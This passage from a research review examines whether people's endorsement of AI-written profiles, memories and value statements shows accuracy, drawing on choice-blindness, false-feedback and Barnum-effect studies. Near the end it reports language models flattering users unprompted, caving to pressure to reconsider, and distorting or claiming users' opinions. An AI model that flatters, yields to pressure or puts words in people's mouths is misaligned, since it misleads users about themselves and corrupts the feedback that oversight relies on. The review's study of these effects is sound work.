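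The choice of model made more difference than the period. Llama's profiles scored highest and were also the longest, averaging 638 characters compared with 396 for Gemini's. Llama often named artists and songs, against its instructions, which makes it easy for people to recognise their own profile. Some of its lead may also reflect a liking for its style rather than its accuracy, because the researchers subtracted the same decoy rating from every model's profiles. A model whose style people like will therefore gain even if they would like its decoys just as much. The published test comparing models also seems to include the decoys, because its figures fit 1,088 ratings (64 × 17) rather than the 768 that people gave to their own profiles.

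Three profiles of one person, all written from the same list of tracks, got a 4, a 7 and a 4. Only Gemini's, which got the 7, mentioned that the person seemed to use music for relaxation. In their comments, volunteers complained of invented track names and of genres the model had picked up from one much-played song. One was sad that the profiles, which were based on listening behaviour, left out Carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they love but rarely stream because they don't know how to find good tracks.

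Nobody could edit the profiles. The ratings only weakly predicted how well a profile worked for recommending songs, so a service that tuned its profiles for good recommendations might end up with profiles that people don't recognise.

### Profiles designed for editing

In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed that recommender systems, which choose the films or songs to show someone, should work entirely from a short text that the person can read and rewrite. They give the example of an invented film fan whose first summary says that they dislike romantic comedies. The edited summary says that they like the "more refined" ones, dislike violence unless the cinematography is great, and like Pixar films but have seen them all.

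That edit would be hard to score. It reverses one claim, adds conditions to others and includes facts that no model could have inferred. It also lengthens the text from 28 words to about 70, although Radlinski and colleagues argue that people will edit only if it takes minimal effort and visibly improves their recommendations. They also note that a longer summary can be more accurate but is harder to check.

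Later work mostly tested whether a system responds to edits, without relying on users to make them. *TEARS* (2024) simulates a user correcting a large or a small mistake in a summary. For *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024), two computer scientists edited profiles while working through 45 searches. The researchers explain that ordinary users would have needed a longer study to make enough edits. LACE, a system by Mysore and colleagues, lets people select or deselect concepts in their profile, according to *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024).

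Ramos and colleagues had a model write user profiles from people's reviews. Because the average review gave 4 out of 5, the vast majority of profiles contain only likes, as *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) acknowledges. A person could call every sentence of such a profile correct and still want to add their dislikes, which an accuracy rating would miss.

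### Interests on Instagram

Meta runs an editable profile on a much larger scale. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm page. A language model proposes interests from a person's recent activity, and the software checks whether enough of that activity supports each one, then displays a selection. Users can add or remove interests, and their changes override whatever the model infers later.

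In a review of the displayed interests, which included no decoys, 393 users gave 7,261 ratings, about 18 each, and rated about 88.5% of the interests accurate. Of the rejected interests, 41% reflected things that people had watched without being personally interested, and 29% reflected a passing interest.

The 88.5% figure also doesn't account for interests the model missed. In a separate test, users confirmed proposed interests and named others the model had left out. About 81% of the first ten interests from Meta's model matched the resulting lists, but those ten covered only 29% of the interests on the lists. Some of this shortfall was inevitable because ten entries can't cover all of a long list.

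The system stores every accepted addition and removal, and parts of it have run for more than a year. Guo and colleagues report what happens after an edit, but not what share of users make one. On the day users add interests, they get a matching video for 80% of those interests on average. Guo and colleagues also mention research by Sun, Wu and others on how people revise such summaries.

### Propositions with a stated confidence

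Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that reads someone's emails or screenshots and writes propositions about them, such as "P4 is unhappy with their job". The system also rates its confidence in each one from 1 to 10.

In the first trial, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails, then marked a sample of its propositions as right or wrong. The sample covered all levels of confidence. They marked 76% as right, including every proposition with a confidence of 10. The researchers also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far the stated confidence was from the verdicts:

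Brier score = average of (confidence − verdict)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, the verdict is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and a lower score is better. The system scored 0.17, close to the 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24) it would have scored by giving everything a confidence of 0.76.

In the second trial, five people ran the system on their own computers for five days. They marked 79% of the sampled propositions as right, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.17 from a constant prediction of 0.79 or the 0.25 from a constant 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues call the propositions calibrated in both trials, which is generous for the second. They say the errors came mostly from underconfidence, meaning the system gave low scores to propositions that people then confirmed. So in the email trial, a top score was good evidence that a proposition was right, but a low score was poor evidence that it was wrong.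 A product that showed only high-confidence statements would get a higher endorsement rate but hide many correct statements.

Some of the confirmed propositions were hard to deny, such as one that the person was aware of the risks of investing, including the possible loss of money. The researchers recognised that an accurate proposition can be trivial, so they also had people compare the full system's output with that of two simplified versions. All three versions had about the same accuracy in yes-or-no verdicts, between 73% and 76%, but people preferred the full system's propositions in 62% of comparisons, against 46% and 42% for the simplified versions.

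Users could edit or delete propositions, but the article doesn't report how often they did. The interviews suggest that a deletion wouldn't always mean a proposition was false, because users may also remove true ones that make them uncomfortable. P3 would have hidden propositions about their abilities "even if they were true", and P1 found some propositions judgmental. In the email trial, people could skip any proposition that violated their privacy, and they flagged 7 of the 180 from the full system.

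### What chatbots remember

ChatGPT keeps short notes about its users, called memories, and uses them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined chat histories donated by 80 users, which contained 2,050 memories from 65 of them. Only 84 of the memories (4%) followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "forget". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 4.6% of 7,051 memory updates came from a direct command.

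Many of these notes resemble value statements. According to Dash and colleagues, 52% of the memories contained psychological information, and 73% of those recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals. Their examples include a memory that the user "has expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life".

The researchers checked the memories against the chats but didn't ask the users about them. They describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users wrote, but they measured the share of a memory's words that appear in the user's context. For the 84% figure, that context includes earlier memories, so ChatGPT's own notes count as part of the evidence for its later ones. The figure falls to 47% when the context is only the message that prompted the memory. A model that judged meaning rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically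 inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana.

The analysis doesn't show how many memories people later deleted. Requests made in the chat can also be a misleading record of deletions. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reports that asking ChatGPT to forget something doesn't remove it. Users have to delete the entry itself. Someone can therefore object to the text in conversation without changing it, as in the values card pilot.

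### Wording suggested in a person's name

Studies of AI-suggested messages have better records of what users do with the AI's text, because the writer has to act on each suggestion before sending a message. In an experiment by Argyle and colleagues, 1,574 people discussed gun policy online with someone who disagreed with them. In some conversations, a GPT-3 assistant held back one partner's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the other person's point, one validated their right to hold it, and one was more polite.

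The article reports that people accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two-thirds, but both counts look doubled. Only one partner per conversation received suggestions, and the conversations were supposed to end after four. If half of the 787 conversations had the assistant, people could have accepted at most about 1,570 suggestions. The article also says that suggestions replaced 899 messages, exactly half of 1,798. Halving both counts doesn't change the share, so people still refused about a third of the time. The article doesn't separately count suggestions that people edited before sending.

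In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 73 Indians and 76 Americans each wrote two short texts on subjects such as a favourite festival. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time in grey text, which writers could accept with the Tab key or ignore by continuing to type.

| Average per text | Indian participants | American participants |
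|---|---|---|
| Share of displayed suggestions that writers accepted | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Share of the final text that came from the AI | 44.0% | 17.7% |
| Modification rate | 7.9% | 6.0% |

Indian participants accepted about twice as many of the suggestions they saw as American participants did, and the AI supplied about two and a half times as much of their final text. The two groups modified suggestions at similar rates. The article defines the modification rate as a share of all suggestions, but this can't be right, because the Americans would then have modified more suggestions than they accepted. It is probably a share of accepted suggestions. If so, writers in both countries rarely changed suggestions they had accepted, although texts with no accepted suggestions may pull the average down.

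The study doesn't establish why the groups differed, but it shows that a group's acceptance rate can reflect its habits of using AI as well as the quality of the text. A project that compares endorsement rates across countries could therefore confuse the two.

Some participants first saw a chart of "the AI's values", which the researchers made from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. Among those who saw it without first answering the questions themselves, the AI's share of the final text was 24%, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. Americans who saw the chart accepted slightly more suggestions than those who didn't, but the AI's share of their text was about half as large. Someone looking only at accepted suggestions would have concluded that the chart had no effect on Americans, or the opposite effect.

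Studies of editing can also exclude the people who don't edit. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) asked 100 people to revise AI drafts to match their own style. Following a preregistered plan, the researchers dropped everyone who never edited a draft or didn't finish, which left 81. That makes sense for a study of how people edit, but the remaining data can't show how many people accept a draft unchanged.

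In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared their own descriptions of what they needed with a model's revisions. They rated the revisions higher on average, including on how well they matched what the person meant. In 43% of the 130 comparisons, they said the revision had correctly added something they hadn't mentioned. As with the values cards, they may have recognised a real need or adopted one that the model proposed, and a log of edits wouldn't show which.

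### Effort and defaults

The designs differ in what happens when a person does nothing. Typing past grey text counts as refusing the suggestion, while ignoring an entry in Instagram's interests or ChatGPT's memories keeps it. Argyle and colleagues' participants had to choose. An indifferent person would therefore lower the acceptance rate in the first design and raise it in the second, so the 10% in Gao's study and the two-thirds in Argyle's can't be compared. Gao's software also requested a new suggestion every half second, so many suggestions may have gone unread.

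For a summary that stays in place unless someone changes it, the share of people who edit depends on several steps:

share who edit = (share who read it) × (share of readers who find a mistake) × (share of those who bother to fix it)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30% of users open their summary, half of those find a mistake, and 40% of those correct it. Then 6% of all users edit their summary. The company could correctly report that 94% of users left their summary unchanged, while a survey of the people who read it would also correctly find that half saw a mistake.

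Gao and colleagues say one reason people leave a mistake alone is satisficing, or taking the first acceptable option to save time and effort. A roughly correct summary is acceptable. Fixing a mistake may also bring little benefit, or none that the user can see. In a randomised test at Meta, interests that users had removed were 11.8% less likely to reappear the same day with an improved filter than with the existing one, so the existing filter was letting some of them back in. People who remove an interest and see it again may not bother next time.

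Logs can also exaggerate disagreement. Radlinski and colleagues want people to be able to write down aspirations, so someone might delete an accurate statement about their past because they want a different future. On Instagram, people liked videos that matched their declared interests more often than other recommendations (11.6% compared with 9.9%), but they also skipped them sooner and spent 10% less time on them. This compares different videos and is not an experiment, but it suggests that what people say they want, which edits record, can differ from what holds their attention, which summaries written from viewing history mostly record.

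### From tastes to values

The effects of effort and defaults probably carry over to value statements, because they depend more on the task than on the subject. The rates carry over much less well. People can check a music profile against songs they remember playing, and an invented track is an obvious mistake. They have no such definite check for "you value independence", so they may find fewer errors in a value statement even if it contains more. But they may care more about being misdescribed as selfish than as a fan of zouk, and so correct it more readily. The studies of taste can't show which effect is larger.

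The clearest lesson from these records for values is that the evidence a model starts from can be misleading. Instagram users rejected interests mostly because watching something didn't mean they cared about it. A chatbot faces the same problem when it infers values from requests for help, since someone who asks for ten cover letters may care little about their career. Similarly, when models inferred values from a month of casual chat, silence on a subject looked like indifference to it.

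Researchers could test whether people who leave a summary unedited agree with it by putting a known mistake in it. If most people who open the summary correct the mistake, leaving the rest alone is good evidence that they agree with it. If most people leave the mistake in, an unedited summary is weak evidence of agreement, and researchers could ask them afterwards whether they had missed the mistake, hadn't cared or had come to believe it.

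## Experiments in which people accept statements that contradict their answers

For about twenty years, psychologists have altered records of what people said or chose, presented the records to them as their own, and counted how often they objected. The share of alterations that people do not object to is the false acceptance rate. An endorsement rate is hard to interpret without it, because a person's endorsement is informative only if they would probably have rejected a statement that misrepresented them.

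In the first of these experiments, in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographs of faces. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% still counted as missed after the experiment ended, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. The researchers called this choice blindness. Strangers' faces are easy to confuse, though, and few people care much which one they picked. Later experiments on moral and political opinions are closer to value statements.

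### A questionnaire that reverses its own statements

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to fill in a survey. About half of them rated 12 general moral principles, and the others rated 12 issues then in the Swedish news. The survey worked like this:

1. The volunteer rates each statement from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree") on a two-page form attached to a clipboard. Some statements on the first page are on a lightly glued slip of paper, which hides reversed versions printed underneath.
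2. To reach the second page, the volunteer folds the first over the back of the clipboard. The slip sticks to a patch of stronger glue there and comes off.
3. The volunteer turns back to the first page, where the old ratings now stand beside reversed statements. Someone who gave an 8 to forbidding government surveillance of email now seems to have given an 8 to permitting it.
4. The experimenter asks the volunteer to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed, and checks each one by asking "so you do agree that...?"
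5. Afterwards the experimenter asks whether anything seemed odd, then reveals the trick and asks whether the volunteer had suspected it. A reversal counts as noticed if the volunteer now says that it had felt wrong.

The last rule probably overstates how often people noticed, since it's tempting to claim a suspicion after learning of the trick. Even under that rule, volunteers noticed only 47% of the reversals, and 69% of volunteers missed at least one of their two. Those who objected immediately thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

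Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of participants' explanations of the reversed answers. All three agreed that 53% of the participants argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

People noticed reversals more often when they held the view strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals of a 1 or 9 rating, which turned complete agreement into complete disagreement or vice versa. Volunteers who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest, so a project can't identify people whose endorsements are reliable by asking how firm their values are.

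### False summaries

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the false feedback included a summary, which makes it a closer parallel to a value statement. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, 113 people rated 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions. The experimenter watched them, filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side, and secretly stuck it over the original. People explained about four altered answers each and corrected 22% of them. The experimenter and the participant then added up the answers on the altered sheet to see which coalition they favoured.

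The total put 92% of the participants on the side opposite to their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. Yet 53% of the participants had corrected at least one answer, so catching one mistake didn't prevent people from endorsing a total based on the mistakes they had missed. They had good reason to accept it, because they had watched the experimenter add it up from answers that seemed to be theirs. A value statement isn't added up in front of people this way, so they may feel freer to reject it.

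Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, also gave a comparison group accurate summaries of their answers. In New York in 2016, people placed Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on scales for 12 traits, and the experimenter covertly moved the most lopsided ratings towards the middle. Most participants were then told that their answers were mainly "open-minded". Judges found that 94% of them gave reasons for this, compared with 90% of the comparison group, who were explaining their real scores.

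On those figures, the discrimination gap is slightly below zero. About a quarter of the altered group had given mostly moderate answers, so the summary was true of them. Even if all of those people justified it, roughly nine in ten of the others did too. "Open-minded" is also a compliment, and the researchers suspect that people would have accepted "wishy-washy" less readily.

### Replications

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues repeated the Swedish design before Argentina's 2015 election, with 56 people in the street and about 2,500 online. The table shows how many altered answers people accepted in each experiment.

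| Study | What people had rated | Altered answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral principles and issues, on paper | 53% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Swedish election issues, on paper | 78% |
| Rieznik and colleagues | Argentine election issues, on paper | 60% |
| Rieznik and colleagues | The same issues, online | 55% |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Clinton's and Trump's traits, on paper | 88% |
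| Strandberg and colleagues | The same traits, online | 59% |

The basic result replicates, but correction rates vary widely. The two American experiments asked about the same traits, and people corrected 12% of the changes on paper but 41% online. Strandberg and colleagues offer several explanations. Paper forms don't normally change by themselves, whereas people are used to websites losing or garbling answers. The online participants were also told to look over their answers and didn't have to defend them aloud.

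The effect on votes didn't replicate. In Sweden, 48% of participants ended up undecided or with a changed voting intention, but that includes 12% who were undecided throughout. Among Argentines interviewed in the street, no one who had named a candidate switched. So people can accept false answers, and even a false summary, without acting on them.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports that people's views moved towards altered answers they had accepted as their own. According to Scientific American, the shift lasted up to a week and was larger when people had argued for the new position. If a project checks a value statement by asking the person again a few days later, the second yes may partly result from the first.

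### People who notice and say nothing

In most of these experiments, researchers know that someone noticed a change only if the person says so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), tested whether people notice changes without mentioning them. They asked 41 people to choose one colour photograph from each of 30 pairs on a computer, and swapped the choice in 8 of them. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to.

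Some participants who kept quiet assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Nine of the ten people who never objected thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at their real choices, whether or not they objected, which suggests surprise.

In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the unreported swaps. That figure depends heavily on how easy the pictures are to remember, and it may not apply to opinions on a paper form, where no computer error could explain the change. Still, the Argentine data also suggest that people notice some changes they don't report, since people online were less confident in altered answers even when they didn't correct them.

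This is a serious objection to the claim that people don't know their own minds. Endorsement rates are still unreliable, though, because someone who sees a mistake and clicks yes counts the same as someone who missed it. If people mostly keep quiet out of politeness or confusion, a project can improve its figures by telling them that the AI makes mistakes and that finding them is part of the task.

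### Swapped choices and AI-written opinions

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the design to the kind of data companies use to train chatbots. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two AI responses and the model learns from their choices. Wu had 50 people on Prolific make 20 such choices each. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification.

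Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant picked an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the response swapped in for it, which calls Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% that passed is the highest false acceptance rate in any of these experiments, but it mixes different things:

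| What the justification referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself, as an objection | 9% |
| The response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either | 35.5% |

Participants who justified their real choice may not have reread the page. Only the 21% clearly adopted the substituted text. Participants were also judging chatbot responses to other people's questions, which they had little reason to care about, so 91% is probably close to the highest rate to expect for statements about a person's own values.

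Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many such choices aren't preferences, because people often answer without holding an opinion or make one up on the spot. When those people accept a reversed version of their answer, they aren't exactly making an error, since the original was no truer than the altered one. But their endorsement shouldn't count as evidence that a statement is accurate either.

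When an AI summary misstates a person's opinion, the error is usually milder than a reversal. In the best data, from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 British writers edited the AI version of their opinion only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were slight. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Readers who didn't know which text was which thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme views (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confidence (by 7.8 points). The writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

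A shift of 4.5 points is small, and some writers may have undersold their convictions in their own paragraph. The results of the researchers' attempts to fix the problem are more worrying. Warning writers about the distortion had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. Steering the model towards text truer to the writer's stance reduced the distortion, but writers then accepted the text less often, so a project that chose its prompts by endorsement rate would have picked the less accurate version.

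AI text can also be too neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on AI than among those who didn't use it. The writers in the British study had told the model their position, which may explain why their texts moved away from neutrality instead.

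People do object to some misstatements. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI rewrote people's negative thoughts more positively, in the first person. Some participants felt that it denied their feelings, and one said "it's putting words in my mouth". People may find it harder to notice when an AI credits them with ideas that aren't theirs. The essay *Dead Cognitions* (2026) argues that chatbots present their own ideas as the user's and that users easily overlook this, but it gives no figure for how often users notice.

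### Discounting a raw endorsement rate

With an estimate of false acceptance, one can work out how many statements were accurate. Let E be the endorsement rate, a the share of statements that are accurate, h the share of people who say yes to an accurate statement, and f the false acceptance rate. Then:

E = a × h + (1 − a) × f

a = (E − f) / (h − f)

If 90% of people endorse their statement, including everyone with an accurate statement (h = 1) and 55% of people with a wrong one, then the share of accurate statements is a = (0.90 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 78%. The table shows the same calculation for false acceptance rates from the experiments above.

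| False acceptance rate | E = 90%, h = 100% | E = 90%, h = 95% | E = 97%, h = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (most strongly held moral views) | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| 55% (Argentine issues, online) | 78% | 88% | 93% |
| 78% (Swedish issues, on paper) | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| 88% (candidates' traits, on paper) | 17% | 29% | 75% |
| 91% (AI responses) | Impossible | Impossible | 67% |

An endorsement rate of 90% could therefore occur at almost any level of accuracy. "Impossible" means that people endorsed the real statements less often than we assumed they would endorse wrong ones, so at least one input must be wrong.

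Small errors change the result more as f approaches h, because the formula divides by the difference between them. With 500 people, a 90% endorsement rate has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. If the false acceptance rate is 78%, the margin of error on the formula's result is 12 points, without counting any uncertainty in the 78%. In the New York experiment, people justified false summaries at least as often as true ones, so the formula gives no usable answer.

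The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Each statement is either accurate or wrong, with nothing in between.
- People accept the AI's own mistakes as often as they accept alterations planted by researchers.
- The people who are quickest to agree are no more likely than others to receive a wrong statement.
- E, h and f come from the same question, put to similar people, with the same treatment of edits and dropouts.

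The second is the weakest, which is why the table shouldn't be used to correct the values card pilot's 89.1%.

### When the statement paraphrases a long conversation

A reversed answer can be checked against the person's mark on a form, but after a long interview someone has to read the transcript and decide whether a statement contradicts it. The card titled "Religious Adherence" contradicted nothing the woman wrote, but it left out the word "Christian", which mattered most to her. Omissions and changes of emphasis are probably harder to notice than reversals, which would lead people to accept more inaccurate statements. A longer delay between answering and judging would have the same effect. People in the choice blindness experiments had given their answers minutes earlier, whereas those in the chatbot study by Yun and colleagues were judging statements based on a month of chat.

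Other differences should lower the rate of false acceptance. Participants in the paper experiments thought they were looking at their own marks, so they had to accept them or conclude that they had made a mistake. Someone reading an AI's statement can blame the AI, just as the online participants could blame the software. A single yes to the statement also covers several claims, so researchers need to measure false acceptance line by line as well as for the whole text.

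It's also harder to say when accepting a statement is a mistake. In the study of communication style by Shang and colleagues, one participant saw the AI's evidence and concluded that they had been underestimating how much they talk. The new view contradicts their earlier answer, but it may well be true. It's less clear that P6 learned something true when he gave up his own rating on national security after reading the AI's explanation.

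A second model could compare the statement with the transcript, since it doesn't depend on memory. Wu tested fifteen models by calmly and falsely telling them they had chosen the other response. Nine of them accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time when they could still see their earlier reasoning. But when the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice and pressed it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Newer models may resist pressure better, but a checker should see only the transcript and the statement, not which answer anyone hopes for.

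Researchers could test value statements as directly as preference summaries by reversing one line in a random half of the statements and counting how many people object to it. They should then show everyone the unaltered text, because participants who accept a false line may otherwise go on believing it.

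## Which features of a statement make people accept it

In a 2016 experiment, New Yorkers defended a false summary that called them "open-minded". The word is both vague and flattering, so the experiment can't show which quality made people accept the summary. Testing that requires changing one feature of a text and keeping the rest the same. Hardly any researchers have done this with value statements, but psychologists have done it for decades with personality feedback, so most of the experimental evidence comes from there.

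An invented example shows what is at stake. A woman tells an AI interviewer that her brother once asked her to encourage his business plan. She told him it would cost him his house, and he didn't speak to her for a month. She says she would rather he hated her for a month than lost the house. A model could write any of these statements from her story:

| Version | Statement | What a yes commits her to |
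|---|---|---|
| Specific | "When someone close to you is about to make a costly mistake, you tell them, even if they only want your support." | Speaking up in a recognisable kind of situation |
| General | "You care about honesty and about the people close to you." | Almost nothing, since she could have encouraged her brother and still agreed |
| Hedged | "When someone close to you is about to make a costly mistake, you sometimes tell them." | Having spoken up now and then |
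| Flattering | "You have the courage to tell the people you love what others are afraid to say." | Being braver than other people, which she never claimed |

She could honestly accept all four versions. Someone who speaks up one time in ten would have to reject the specific version but could accept the other three.

### General statements

The classic experiment is in Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He had 39 psychology students fill in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading, ambitions and so on. A week later he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book.

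The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 (87%) chose 4 or 5. They then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted about 10 of the 13.

| Statement, shortened | Students who marked it true (of 39) |
|---|---|
| You tend to be critical of yourself | 38 |
| At times you seriously doubt your decisions | 38 |
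| You prefer some change and variety | 37 |
| You have a great need for people to like you | 28 |
| Your sexual adjustment has caused you problems | 18 |
| Some of your aspirations are pretty unrealistic | 12 |

Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect 5, but only two marked all 13 statements as true, so at least 14 gave a perfect score to a sketch containing something they didn't accept. Forer concluded that people's overall judgments are less trustworthy than their judgments of each statement. The same problem arises when someone approves a whole values card with one yes.

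This is the Barnum effect, named after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to have a little something for everybody. In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the research, Dickson and Kelly (1985) argue that people accept many of these statements because the statements fit them, not because they are gullible. Nearly everyone is self-critical at some point, so nearly everyone should agree with a statement that they are.

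The students' mistake was to trust the questionnaire. All but one rated it 4 or 5 as a way of revealing personality, although Forer hadn't used their answers. A project makes the same mistake if it takes people's acceptance of a general statement as evidence that its AI understood them.

Forer's experiment doesn't show that generality raises acceptance, because nobody received a more specific sketch for comparison. The differences in acceptance between his 13 statements are only suggestive, since the statements also vary in subject and in how embarrassing they are. Most later studies copied his design and lack the same comparison.

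The Barnum effect still appears in recent studies. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 students took a short fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. Of these, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists. In the experiments for *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, every participant got the same vague personality report, supposedly from an algorithm. Participants rated its accuracy 6.71 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers used the report to make people trust the fictitious algorithm before the main task.

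Most of this evidence comes from students. Hunt and Biggs (2011), in *Gullibility and Psychometrics*, found that employees may be less ready to accept false personality descriptions than earlier research suggests. But Dickson and Kelly cite a 1958 study in which personnel managers and industrial supervisors accepted general profiles as readily as students did. Both findings may be right, because general profiles usually aren't false.

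### Flattering statements

In 1955 Sundberg noticed that the profiles people accepted most readily contained five favourable statements for every unfavourable one, compared with two to one in the least accepted profiles. This is a correlation, and the profiles differed in other ways. Several researchers then varied the favourability of a profile deliberately, and Dickson and Kelly report that people accepted the favourable versions more readily, with one exception. In that experiment, the researchers inferred acceptance from people's comments instead of asking for a rating. When other researchers repeated it with ratings, people accepted the favourable version more readily.

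Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, ran a modern version with 238 people. Participants invested $10,000 of pretend money over ten rounds and then read predictions about how they would invest in future. The researchers had fixed the predictions in advance. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read flattering predictions that they would invest rationally and earn higher returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would earn less.

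People rated the flattering predictions as more valid than the unflattering ones (4.89 compared with 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 7), according to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a thesis on the same experiment. They also rated the flattering predictions as more personalised (5.18 compared with 3.70), although neither set was based on how they had played.

If both scales run from 0 to 100, the difference in validity is 20 points. In the chatbot study by Yun and colleagues, people rated answers based on their own chats 26 points higher than answers from random profiles. The texts and questions were too different to compare strictly, but flattery can evidently shift ratings about as much as real information about a person does.

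However, a favourable statement may also be true of more people. "You are well liked" probably fits more students than "you are disliked", so some people who prefer the compliment are right. Dickson and Kelly mention this objection. It also applies to Lee and colleagues' experiment, where careful investors had good reason to reject a prediction that they would be impulsive. A better test would describe the same behaviour in two tones, such as "you stand by your decisions" and "you are slow to change your mind".

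*Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* reports an experiment that partly avoids the objection, because the researchers knew how well each trainee teacher had performed. Participants accepted overly positive feedback more readily than overly negative feedback. The effect was small, and the feedback concerned a skill rather than what people care about.

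Flattery can also make a statement harder to accept. The psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they think badly of themselves. In his experiments, people with low self-esteem tended to find unfavourable feedback more accurate than praise, although it made them feel worse. They might therefore struggle to accept a statement that praises their generosity.

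The two findings are compatible. Most people think fairly well of themselves, so praise usually matches their self-image and is accepted more on average. This fits the ratings in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which varied more for unflattering predictions (standard deviation 1.79) than for flattering ones (1.32), as one would expect if some people recognised themselves in the unflattering ones. But the pattern could have other causes, and the researchers didn't test this one.

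Language models make the problem worse because they tend to flatter even when not told to. The thesis links this to companies training chatbots on people's ratings, which rewards answers that users like over answers that are true. It also cites a study in which ingratiating remarks from an AI made consumers more willing to accept its product recommendations. In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison found that ChatGPT had praised his "natural ability to create tools that are both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful", based only on a note that he had built some open-source projects. That compliment would suit almost any programmer, and few would object to it, though one anecdote can't show how often this happens.

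Flattery in one line may also affect whether people accept the others. Dickson and Kelly describe two studies in which people's acceptance of an unfavourable statement depended on whether the rest of the profile was favourable. Researchers who plant a false line in a value statement should therefore expect different results when the rest of the text is flattering than when it is neutral.

### What people believe about the text

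People can rate a profile as more accurate when they believe it was written specifically for them. In a 1972 experiment, Snyder and Larson gave everyone the same general profile, but told some people that it was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Several later experiments found the same, though in two others the difference was too small to rule out chance.

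Davies (1997), in *Evaluation of Self-Relevant Information*, found that 71 students rated personality statements as more accurate when they received them as feedback than when they read them as test items. This complicates comparisons between people's ratings of AI-written value statements and their questionnaire answers. Someone might give "tradition matters to you" a 4 on a questionnaire but a 5 when it is presented as a finding about them.

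Projects normally tell people that a statement comes from their own answers, so this effect probably contributes to every endorsement rate. It cancels out of the discrimination gap only if people believe the decoy also comes from their answers.

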